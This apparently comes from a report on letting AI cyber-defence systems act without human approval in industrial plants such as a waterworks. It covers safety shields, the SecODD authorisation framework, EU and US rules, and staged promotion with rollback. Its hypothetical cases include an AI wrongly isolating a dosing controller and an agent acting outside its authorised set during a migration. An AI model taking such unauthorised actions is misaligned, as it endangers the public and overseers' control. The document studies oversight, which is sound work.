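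Kang and colleagues propose a different condition for security operations centres. They would authorise autonomous defence only if its actions are bounded, people can interrupt them, the organisation can recover from them, and investigators can reconstruct what happened from records. For each scenario, an auditor checks the tamper-evident logs, arrangements for human intervention, rollback procedures and controls on moving to a safe state, then gives a pass or fail. A plant could use such an audit without waiting for new standards or testing the AI for 82 years. But the audit would not measure how often the AI makes mistakes, and recovery would do little for customers who had already received untreated water because of a wrong response.

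### Certifying only the safety shield

A plant could instead leave the AI uncertified and certify only its safety shield, the fixed check that every proposed action must pass. Ghanem's shield for ADS-OT has five hard constraints:

- The AI must not actively scan fragile PLCs.
- It must not make unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems.
- It must not change how the network is divided during an emergency, unless someone has approved the change in advance.
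- It must not restrict write commands during a safety-critical recovery.
- Its actions must not delay control traffic beyond a set limit.

Unlike a learned policy, these constraints are requirements that an engineer can write as code and trace to tests. They work only if each action is precisely defined. "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague to check because the shield cannot determine what the action would interrupt. Ghanem therefore recommends a catalogue that specifies each action's assets, duration, side effects, required approval and rollback.

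The shield's logic may also be small enough to test completely. If it uses five yes-or-no conditions to judge 12 types of action, there are 2⁵ × 12 = 384 combinations, and testers can try them all instead of estimating the logic's failure probability from thousands of random trials. The supplier can retrain the AI without invalidating the shield's certificate, as long as the shield and the catalogue stay the same. An attacker who fools the AI still can't make it take an action that a working shield forbids.

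*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies similar reasoning to cars. The car standard, ISO 26262, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. As a route to certification, the paper proposes pairing a complex AI that performs a grade D function with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower grade, such as B. If the monitor detects a failure, it triggers a verified safe state. The monitor's lower grade is questionable, because under the standard's usual rules for dividing a requirement between two parts, if one part meets no safety grade, the other must meet the full grade. A shield for an uncertified AI at the waterworks would likewise have to be reliable enough for the worst action it is supposed to prevent.

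The comparison with cars is also limited because a car's monitor can often stop the car, but a plant under attack may have no equally safe default. If the shield blocks a response, the intruder stays connected, and if it shuts down the plant, the intruder may have achieved their aim. The shield can prevent harmful actions but cannot make the AI notice an attack or choose a useful response, so certifying the shield would not show that the AI is a good defender.

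To enforce the constraint on write commands, the shield also needs accurate information about whether a safety-critical recovery is under way. If that information comes from a work-order system that the night shift has not updated, or from a server that the intruder controls, the shield will give the wrong result even if its logic is flawless. The certificate would therefore have to cover the shield's inputs as well as its code. It would also have to cover the route to the equipment, because the AI must have no way to send commands that bypass the shield.

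Finally, actions that are acceptable alone may be harmful in combination. Closing one remote session is minor, but closing all of them at a hundred pumping stations could leave the company unable to operate its network. The shield must therefore also limit how many actions the AI can take within a given time. Stricter limits make the shield safer but leave the AI less to do. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can constrain an AI so tightly that it merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour, which removes the benefit of using AI. The plant might then as well use the fixed rules alone, which are easier to certify.

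## Do laws and regulators allow an AI to respond alone?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on AI that responds to cyberattacks without human approval. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes, such as product safety or power grid reliability, so whether the rules apply to a defensive AI depends mainly on which industry uses it and what its mistakes could disrupt.

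### When EU law treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI. One list of high-risk uses covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a 2022 directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI falls outside the list when an organisation without that status uses it. A regional water company might have the status while a small rural waterworks does not. The list does not include car factories or chemical plants.

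AI in a factory can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the list of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a machine's safety component, and a separate program that monitors the plant's network would not normally count as one.

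The amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A defensive AI might meet the second test even though it isn't installed to control chlorine levels, because a wrong response could change them.

### Does an AI that isolates controllers fit the cybersecurity exclusion?

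Under a recital in the Act's preamble, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

The European Commission's draft guidelines repeat the exclusion and apply it to an AI honeypot, a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. A system can therefore act without approval and still be excluded. A second example, on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, is a cybersecurity monitor for power grids that only alerts security staff and operates independently of the OT that controls the grid. An AI with permission to isolate a controller does not fit this example, because it does more than alert staff and is not independent of the controls.

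Other examples on the page suggest that the power to intervene matters. The Commission excludes a system that warns of power cuts, partly because a false warning does not itself cause one. It also excludes a patrol robot in a heating plant because the robot can only detect problems. But the guidelines' list of safety functions includes triggering a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs.

Applied to the waterworks, and assuming that it is a critical entity, the rules suggest the following:

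| What the AI may do | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Alert staff to suspicious traffic | Excluded, like the Commission's grid monitor |
| End a vendor's session on the remote-access server | Probably excluded, because the dosing pumps run without the vendor |
| Isolate the dosing PLC | Uncertain, because the purpose is security but a mistake could lead to a wrong dose |
| Stop the dosing pump when the dose looks dangerous | High-risk, because the purpose is to prevent physical harm |

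A supplier could argue that isolating the PLC is still purely a security measure, because the guidelines classify infrastructure AI by its protective function and exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and an intruder is a third party. However, the Commission also lists cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site as high-risk, even though they are used to keep third parties out.

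The opposing argument is that if wrongly isolating the PLC could injure someone, the AI meets the second test in the definition whatever its purpose, because the definition has no exception for cybersecurity. Mondaq's legal commentary *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* also treats purpose and consequence as separate routes to high-risk status for AI in regulated products. But it describes the supplier's stated purpose as the main test for the list that includes infrastructure.

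The definition is the better guide where a mistaken isolation could hurt people, because an article outranks a recital. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also take into account whether a backup system would prevent the harm, so a waterworks with an independent chlorine cut-off has a stronger claim to the exclusion than one without. The question remains open for now because, as the guidelines state, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

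The European Commission states in its guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether an AI's purpose is on the high-risk list. An AI that can isolate a given controller should therefore receive the same classification in approval mode as under bounded autonomy. The guidelines also treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by selling detection and isolation as two products.

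### What human oversight the Act requires

If the AI is high-risk, its supplier must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the amended text, states that oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias and have a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state.

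The article does not require a person to approve each response. It does require two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, so the legislators could have required prior approval for infrastructure too. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Veto mode and bounded autonomy could both comply, with rollback used to reverse an action that took less than a second.

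A stop button is harder to design for a defensive AI than for a machine. Suppose someone stops the AI after it has cut off an operator station. If the connection stays cut, the control room still has no view of the plant, but if it is restored automatically, an intruder may get back in. The supplier and the company running the plant have to decide in advance which of these is the safe state, probably separately for each action.

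The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk AI. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must provide competent oversight, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. Six months is about the average dwell time in Palo Alto Networks' data, so a plant that deletes its logs at the legal minimum could lose the record of how an intruder got in around the time it detects the intrusion.

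These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure list, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A supplier could launch a defensive system in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years, although frequent retraining might eventually count as a significant change. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which could affect a municipal waterworks.

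### When an automatic response becomes a reportable incident

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers many plants that the high-risk list leaves out, including those of larger chemical companies and some manufacturers. It requires proportionate security measures, such as procedures for handling incidents and keeping the business running. It neither bans nor requires automatic responses, and its preamble encourages the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks.

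Under the directive, a company's management must approve and oversee its security measures, and managers can be liable if the company breaks these rules. Management therefore cannot easily leave the security team to decide whether an AI may act alone. A director who approves this would need to know which of the AI's responses could stop production.

NIS2 also defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the AI wrongly isolates the dosing PLC and severely disrupts the water supply, the waterworks may have to report that to the authorities as an incident. The directive as adopted requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Member states write the directive into national law, so the details vary.

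The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The law classes intrusion detection and prevention systems as important products and requires an independent assessment before they are sold. The same rules would probably apply to an AI defender whose core function is detecting or blocking intrusions, even if it only advises.

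The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product to minimise its negative effects on the availability of other devices and networks. This is relevant to a defender that cuts connections, but the law sets no acceptable rate of wrong responses. Under the AI Act as amended, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but it must still satisfy the separate rules on accuracy and human oversight.

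### The American power grid

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act, so the rules depend on the sector. NIST's voluntary guide to OT security, SP 800-82, describes responses to an incident that range from doing nothing to shutting down the whole system, though it calls a full shutdown highly unlikely. It recommends a written plan that classifies incidents by their potential impact and sets a response for each, taking into account the effect on the physical process. Software could carry out parts of such a plan, and the guide leaves each plant to decide which ones.

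The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Its cybersecurity standards, called CIP, cover the high-voltage grid and its control centres and set stricter requirements for the most important systems.

Several of them bear on a defensive AI:

- CIP-005 requires utilities to have a way of identifying active remote sessions by vendors and a way of disabling them. It does not reserve the decision for a person, so an AI that ends a vendor's session would be using a capability that the utility must have anyway.
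- CIP-008 requires a response plan with defined roles, and a report within an hour once the utility determines that a reportable incident has occurred.
- CIP-010 requires utilities to authorise and document changes to the configuration of important systems. An AI that reloads a controller with different software could breach this rule unless the utility has approved the change in advance.
- CIP-015, which the federal regulator approved in 2025, requires monitoring inside the most important control networks. Utilities must detect unusual activity and evaluate it to decide what to do next. Advisory mode fits this description well, but the wording does not exclude an automatic decision.

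Giving the AI more authority could also change how NERC's rules classify it. The strictest protections apply to equipment whose misuse or malfunction could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A program that only monitors traffic would usually fall into a separate category for monitoring systems. If it could also cut a substation's control traffic, it might meet the 15-minute test, and the utility would then have to protect it as part of the grid's controls. Like the EU's definition of a safety component, this test depends on the damage the software could do.

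*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a stricter boundary in practice. Its example is an AI that protects a substation by isolating network segments, rerouting traffic and blocking outside sources. Utilities would typically limit the AI to these network actions and forbid it to change the protection relays' logic or operate physical switches without a person's authorisation. The paper presents this as a safety policy, not as a requirement of a particular law.

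The rules for American water systems are much looser. A 2018 federal law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to prepare an emergency response plan, but it does not regulate automatic responses.

### How nuclear scrutiny rises with autonomy

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has linked oversight to autonomy more explicitly. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes four levels of AI use above a level 0 with no AI. The last column shows how these levels correspond to the modes of cyber defence.

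| NRC level | Who decides | Closest mode of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with AI assistance that does not affect safety, security or control | AI that summarises exported logs |
| 2. Collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out the AI's recommendations | Advisory mode |
| 3. Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Veto mode or bounded autonomy |
| 4. Fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Full autonomy |

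According to the plan, higher levels depend less on human oversight and so may need greater regulatory scrutiny. The levels are notional and include no test that an AI can pass to earn more authority. Approval mode falls between levels 2 and 3.

One NRC regulation requires nuclear plants to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattacks. Another has long allowed only licensed operators, and trainees under their supervision, to operate a reactor's controls. Under that rule, other equipment that may affect the reactor's power level can be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. On a natural reading, this bars an AI from isolating such equipment without that consent. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so a plant would need to check the current wording.

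A rule like this works only if the plant knows what affects the reactor. At Hatch, that included a computer on the business network.

### Who answers for a wrong shutdown?

Suppose the AI mistakes a vendor's repair for an attack and isolates the dosing PLC, and the waterworks has to stop supplying water for a day. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that responsibility then spreads across designers, operators, vendors and owners, because no person made the decision at the time. An investigation would look at all of these parties, but people would still be responsible, because under bounded autonomy people chose and approved the permitted actions. Utilities already answer for how they set protection relays, which have disconnected power lines automatically for decades.

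The plant's owner normally answers to the regulator. NIS2 places duties on the company that provides the service, NERC's standards on the registered utility, and nuclear rules on the licence holder. Outsourcing the work does not transfer these duties. A managed security provider, a company that monitors and defends other companies' networks, has its own obligations under NIS2.

Injured people may have a claim against the vendor. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they need not prove negligence. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. The directive does not cover a company's lost production or damage to property used only for business, so the waterworks would have to recover those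 losses from the vendor or security provider under its contract or national law.

Contracts often cap a vendor's liability. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike after the July 2024 outage, which Delta said had cost it about 500 million dollars. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that sum. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, which can allow damages above a contractual cap.

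A plant can also take on the vendor's role by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, under the AI Act, an organisation may become the legal provider of a high-risk system if it builds an agent for a high-risk purpose or uses a general-purpose tool for one. If the waterworks connected a general language model to its dosing controls and told it to stop dangerous doses, the waterworks might have to produce the technical documentation and assess conformity itself. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. But the supplier does not have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

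Each party would need different records to defend its decisions:

| Party | What it would have to show | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | That it set sensible limits and supervised the AI | Signed list of permitted actions, risk assessment, state of the process at the time, attempts to override |
| Vendor | That the product worked as described | Model version, test results, known failure modes, history of updates |
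| Managed security provider | That it stayed within its authority | Division of duties in the contract, changes to settings, times of alerts and calls to the plant |

A general statement that the operator supervises the AI would be weak evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and how to escalate a problem. The clocks on the AI, the remote-access server and the control system also have to agree, or investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI cut the connection before or after the dosing went wrong.

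### What each jurisdiction forbids, allows and leaves open

The table below compares rules on automatic responses to cyberattacks. None of these laws deals specifically with defensive AI, so any ban described in a cell is inferred from a general rule.

| Plant | Forbidden | Allowed on conditions | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU critical entity using high-risk AI | Operating without effective human oversight, once the duties apply | Autonomous response with override, a safe stop and logs | An acceptable rate of wrong responses |
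| Other EU plants under NIS2 | No specific response | Any proportionate response that management has approved and oversees | Which responses need a person's approval |
| US high-voltage grid | Unauthorised configuration changes to covered systems | Ending vendor sessions and other responses that fit the utility's plan and controls | Levels of authority for AI |
| US nuclear plants | Affecting reactor power without a licensed operator's consent | Responses that keep protected systems secure, with more scrutiny at higher autonomy | A test for moving up a level |
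| US waterworks | No specific response under the 2018 law | Responses consistent with the emergency plan | Almost everything about automatic response |

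## How can a plant move from advice to bounded autonomy?

Most of the rules let a plant decide which responses need a person's approval. It can decide this separately for each action, starting in the consultative modes and extending the AI's authority as evidence builds up.

*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes a version of this idea for office IT. It defines an automatic response as low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even when the evidence behind it is wrong. Organisations receive lists of suspicious addresses, websites and files from outside. Software checks whether anyone in the organisation has ever used each item and immediately blocks those nobody has used, since this is unlikely to interrupt any work. Doubtful items go to an analyst. In pilot work, up to 99% of the items that were not false positives passed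 this check.

The check needs no estimate of how likely an attack is. It would work at a plant's outer boundary, where software can block an internet address that nobody has used. It is less useful among the controllers, because something usually depends on each device there.

A good record with one action is weak evidence about another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that an AI can safely replace credentials. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action and always requiring a person's approval for certain actions.

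A formula from Mohsin and colleagues shows why the permanent group matters. They set the AI's autonomy, A, at

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1, and the λs are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and resetting the dosing PLC at the waterworks scores 0.8 for complexity and 1 for risk. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so people keep control. With trust at 0.9 it is 0.91, which counts as fully autonomous on the same scale. As trust approaches 1, risk drops out of the formula altogether. A long enough good record would then let the AI reset the PLC alone, although one mistake could still poison the water.

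Plants have barely begun to extend authority in this way. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the Finnish technology site ETN that no OT network in Finland is known to let AI change how the network operates without human approval. Lindfors expects plants to start with tasks where they can control the possible harm, and to loosen the limits as those tasks go well.

### What SecODD authorises

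Regulators of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. Kang and colleagues, from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University, adapted the idea to cyber defence. Their framework, SecODD, defines the authorised assets, times, data and actions. The table gives their example for an office security centre and a possible equivalent for the waterworks.

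| Part of the set | Allowed in the office example | Restricted in the office example | Possible limit at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production, test accounts | Customer-facing services, important production accounts | The remote-access server but not the dosing PLC |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software deployment | No automatic action while a repair is open |
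| Data | Public and internal | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | Ordinary logs but not the dosing program |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the organisation | Add logging, end one session |

The owner grants permission for each combination of asset, period, data and action. For example, the AI at the waterworks might be allowed to end a session on the remote-access server during normal operation but not during a repair. Three kinds of asset, two periods, two kinds of data and four actions would make 48 combinations, and the owner would list the permitted ones.

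SecODD also gives the AI four control states:

- **Advisory:** the AI proposes an action and a person decides. This covers both advisory and approval mode.
- **Reversible automated:** the AI acts alone if a rollback can undo the action within a set time. One example is isolating a computer for a few minutes.
- **High-impact automated:** the AI carries out serious actions that people authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards. Freezing the account of a critical application is an example.
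- **Halt:** the AI is suspended and keeps only a minimum of authority.

Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move the AI from one state to another. The high-impact state is the hardest to justify in a plant, because staff who review an action the next morning cannot recall water that has already left the works.

The framework treats human oversight as a probability, namely the chance that a qualified person overrides the AI within a time limit, given its control state and the time. Suppose that on night shifts the right person is available 90% of the time, the override channel works 98% of the time, and an available person decides within two minutes 60% of the time. If these are independent, the chance is

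0.9 × 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 53%.

In veto mode, nobody could then stop nearly half of the AI's mistakes at night, so the owner should allow only actions that would be acceptable without a veto. The share of mistakes nobody can stop may be higher during an attack, because an intruder who floods the phone lines makes people harder to reach and also disables the override channel. Logs of acknowledged alerts can mislead too, because someone who clicks "seen" may not have understood the proposal.

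### When a migration looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to the approved bulk migration that an agent mistakes for ransomware, cutting off a service that customers use. An investigation then goes through five steps:

1. It identifies the control state. The agent was in the reversible automated state.
2. It compares the action with the authorised set. The set did not include the migration window, so the action fell outside it.
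3. It uses the logs to find who could have prevented the mistake. The main gap was the owner's, for not passing the change schedule to the agent. The supplier also had to test how sensitive its detector was.
4. It checks the safeguards. The records were complete, the override times were within the limit and the rollback worked.
5. It changes the agent's authority. The agent falls back to advisory whenever information about planned changes is missing, and needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. Repeated false positives on the same kind of important asset suspend its authority.

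Only the check on the authorised set failed, but customers still lost the service. A working rollback can only shorten an outage. An up-to-date calendar would have prevented this one, but the night shift at the waterworks does not always record its calls to the vendor.

The example also misclassifies an action. The agent froze the application's account, which the framework lists as high-impact, yet the investigation treats the whole response as reversible. Specialists made this mistake in a written example, so a plant's staff could make it too.

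An exception in the framework could also backfire. A strong sign of ransomware, together with a recent integrity check, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate production equipment that is normally off limits. During the migration, the same false signal could have both triggered the response and widened the agent's authority to carry it out.

Kang and colleagues evaluated their rules by applying them to assumed facts, without measuring a working security centre, so the results show how an audit would proceed but not whether SecODD reduces mistakes.

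### Catalogues, shields and rollback

An authorised set needs precisely defined actions. Ghanem gives the example "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes", which names the action, the asset and the duration. Each entry in the catalogue also states the expected benefit and the details to record. An entry for the waterworks might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and asset | End one vendor session on the remote-access server |
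| Conditions | No open work order and no program transfer under way |
| Benefit | Removes outside access to the programming workstation |
| Side effect | Interrupts anything the vendor is doing |
| Approval | Control-room operator, until the owner promotes the action |
| Maximum duration | The account stays blocked for 30 minutes |
| Rollback | The operator restores access with one command, rehearsed monthly |

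The safety shield checks every proposal before anything happens. In ADS-OT, which let through the fewest attacks in the simulated factory, the executed action is

- π(b), if Σ(π(b), b) = 1
- a safe fallback, otherwise.

Here b is the system's belief about the attack, π is the learned policy and Σ is the shield, which returns 1 for a permitted action. The fallback may be to change nothing or only increase passive monitoring. If the AI proposes to block write commands while an operator is correcting the chlorine dose, the shield can substitute extra logging. Someone should also receive an alert, because the suspected intruder is still connected.

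*BALLAST* provides evidence against relying on training penalties to teach an AI to avoid forbidden actions. It found that a learned defence disturbed a simulated water plant by changing network addresses at the wrong moment. Its remedy is a shield that uses a model to predict the tank levels and acidity that would follow each proposed change. If the forecast, with a safety margin added, leaves the safe range, the shield keeps the old addresses. The shielded agent never pushed the plant out of the safe range, while an agent trained without the shield did so up to 12 times per episode at first and still two or three times later on.

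In 50 simulated half-hour runs, the shielded defence caused no violations, compared with five for the most similar published design. The shield rejected about 10% of the trained agent's proposals, and protection was slightly weaker, with an attacker's scans succeeding 14.8% of the time, against 12.4% for the other design. Fifty runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is no higher than 5.8% per run. At that rate, a plant running all day would have nearly three violations a day, so the defence would need much longer tests before any use on real equipment. The shield also depends on a learned model, which is harder to certify than a short list of fixed rules. Ghanem wants the shield to be simpler and more conservative than the policy it checks.

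A plant needs a way to undo an action before the AI takes it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security centres that may carry out only reversible actions when it works alone. The agent must attach to the incident ticket an exact undo script that an analyst can run with one click. It first tries each containment measure in a digital twin of the network, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working server that translates names into network addresses. Kang and colleagues add that if a rehearsal fails or recovery takes too long, the AI loses its authority to act until a new test succeeds.

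### Five stages before the first automatic action

Ghanem proposes five stages for introducing ADS-OT:

1. Staff record what the plant has. This includes its equipment, network zones, accounts, remote-access routes, normal communication, safety constraints and critical processes.
2. They choose which controls may adapt. Good early candidates are passive logging, recording of remote sessions, decoys and the order in which analysts see alerts. Changes to network segments and restrictions on commands come much later.
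3. Engineers train the policy in a cyber range or digital twin that includes maintenance, false alarms and delayed data as well as attacks.
4. The system runs in advisory mode. It explains its recommendations and records whether operators accept them.
5. The plant automates only the lowest-risk actions, which are passive and reversible. Serious actions still need approval unless the plant has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

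Running the agent silently before the fourth stage would produce better evidence. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) calls this shadow mode, in which the software records what the agent would have done and shows it to nobody. Because operators decide without seeing the agent's recommendation, their agreement with it is stronger evidence than in advisory mode, where they may simply copy it.

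### One waterworks, action by action

Suppose the waterworks has completed the first three stages and three months of shadow mode. Every response now starts in advisory mode, and the owner decides in advance how much autonomy each may eventually have. The figures and thresholds in this example are illustrative.

| Response action | First possible promotion | Highest permitted mode |
|---|---|---|
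| Extra logging for 30 minutes | After four weeks without storage problems or slow devices | Bounded autonomy |
| Ending a vendor session under the listed conditions | After a clean record in approval mode | Bounded autonomy |
| Isolating one operator station while another works | After a rehearsal in a planned outage | Approval mode |
| Blocking write commands to the dosing PLC | After a rehearsal with manual dosing | Approval mode |
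| Reloading the dosing PLC | None | Advisory mode |

For each proposal, the waterworks records the evidence shown, the AI's version, the shield's verdict, the operator's decision and reasons, and what happened afterwards. Jarmak warns against leaving out rejected proposals and those that nobody answered in time, since their absence makes the AI look better than it is. Changes matter as well. An operator who always corrects which session to end before approving would produce a 100% approval rate for an AI that always picks the wrong one. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, a 2026 paper with a rather narrower system in view, 

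adds a useful distinction. That paper recommends recording the person's decision separately from the technical result, because a firewall error after an approval is not a rejection.

In the first 12 weeks, the AI proposes ending a vendor session 60 times. Operators reject 12 of these proposals, nine because the night shift had phoned the vendor without opening a work order. The owner does not promote the action, and engineers add a "vendor expected" button to the operators' screen and make it one of the AI's conditions. Because the conditions have changed, the count starts again, this time in approval mode.

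Over the next 14 weeks, operators approve all 70 proposals unchanged. The sessions are connections vendors left open and intrusions the owner staged, and ending them interrupted no legitimate work. With 95% confidence, 70 clean proposals rule out an error rate above about 4.2%, by the calculation used earlier for failure-free tests. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule of ten clean approvals on the same grounds, because an error rate as high as 25.9% is still possible after ten. Both work for a company that makes software for controlling AI agents' actions.

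A limit of 4.2% may still be too loose. At 260 proposals a year, it would allow about 11 wrongly ended sessions, costing roughly 55,000 dollars at the earlier figure of 5,000 each. If the owner will accept only two a year, the limit is 2 ÷ 260, or 0.77%, and the AI needs 388 clean proposals in a row, which takes about a year and a half. The owner could use veto mode after the first 70, with a review each morning, and move to bounded autonomy after 388. The earlier cost comparison must also favour acting alone, which for this action requires at least a 3% chance that an alert is real.

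Requiring an unbroken run of clean approvals delays a weak AI more than a good one. Taneja and Weber calculate that an AI with an error rate of 5% would need 392 approvals on average to produce 59 clean ones in a row. By the same formula, an AI that errs once in 200 proposals would need about 69.

Nobody seems to have validated thresholds for promoting a plant's AI from advice to bounded autonomy. Jarmak traces a proposed cutoff of 95% unmodified approvals to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements to support it. *ARC* (2026) suggests that a robot should complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours), but calls its figures proposals. A plant can derive its own limits from how many mistakes it could tolerate in a year, as in the example.

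The AI should not be able to promote itself. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require both evidence and a recorded human authorisation for promotion, while demotion is automatic. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends taking the evidence from sources with independent oversight, such as protected logs and hidden tests. At the waterworks, the head of operations and the head of security would both sign the authorisation, based on logs that the AI cannot edit.

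These events would reduce its authority:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An ended session interrupts a legitimate repair | The action returns to approval mode until staff have fixed the cause |
| Operators veto two of the last ten proposals | The action returns to approval mode |
| Work-order data is missing or more than an hour old | The action returns to approval mode at once |
| A rollback rehearsal fails or takes more than five minutes | The action returns to approval mode until a rehearsal succeeds |
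| The supplier retrains the AI or the plant installs new pumps | The action returns to approval mode and its count restarts |
| An automatic action contributes to a safety-system trip | Every action returns to advisory mode |

The last row resembles the global circuit breaker in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which returns an entire network-repair system to advisory mode when failures rise across all categories. Separate breakers reduce its autonomy for a single kind of incident.

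Returning an action to approval mode after one mistake is strict. An AI that wrongly ended 1% of sessions would lose its authority to act without approval two or three times a year. Weber and Taneja use an error rate as the trigger, so that ordinary variation does not keep changing the AI's level of autonomy. An error-rate trigger suits extra logging. When an action can interrupt a repair, though, finding out what went wrong is worth an occasional return to approval mode.

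### When a clean record misleads

The waterworks record mostly covers harmless sessions, so it shows that the AI rarely interrupts legitimate work but contains little about how it handles a real intruder. At one real intrusion a year, the plant would need 59 years to collect 59 correct responses. Jarmak accepts that a local record can never justify wider autonomy for some actions, even if every result so far has been good.

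The reviewer also influences the record. A tired operator who approves everything produces the same unbroken run of approvals as an excellent AI. Taneja and Weber observe that an approval count measures failures under review, whereas the plant needs to know how often the AI will fail without review. They know of no way to work this out from the record alone.

Staged attacks, preferably by testers who adapt to the AI, can supply some of the missing cases. Shadow mode prevents the AI's recommendations from influencing the operator. After promotion, an engineer who has not seen the AI's reasoning can investigate a random sample of its actions. If the AI ends 260 sessions a year, checking 20% of them means investigating one a week, which a small plant could manage. None of these measures covers an attack nobody has thought of. For the most dangerous actions, the owner's remaining protection is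 the fixed limit on the AI's authority.

### Actions that the plant cannot undo

Whether an action is reversible depends on what the plant is doing as well as on the command. Restoring a network connection may take a second, but it does not return the process to its earlier state. If an isolated controller has tripped the pumps, engineers have to restart them in order. *SENTINEL-RL* classes ending a live session as reversible, which is true if the user is only reading a screen but may be false if a vendor is halfway through loading a program.

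The waterworks can rehearse each rollback during a planned outage and time it until chlorine, pressure and flow are normal again. If reconnecting an operator station takes ten seconds but the operators need 20 minutes to bring the chlorine dose back into range, the rollback time is 20 minutes. An action that fails this test stays in approval mode.

Gentler versions of an action can reduce disruption. *BALLAST* lets messages already in transit finish under the old network addresses before it withdraws those addresses. It lost 0.08% of packets, compared with 5.9% for the rival design that switched abruptly. An AI could similarly refuse new vendor sessions but let an existing program transfer finish, although this is the wrong choice if the intruder is loading the program.

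A maximum duration for each block limits the harm if nobody notices a mistake. But an intruder can wait it out and come back, so the AI should alert a person before the block expires.

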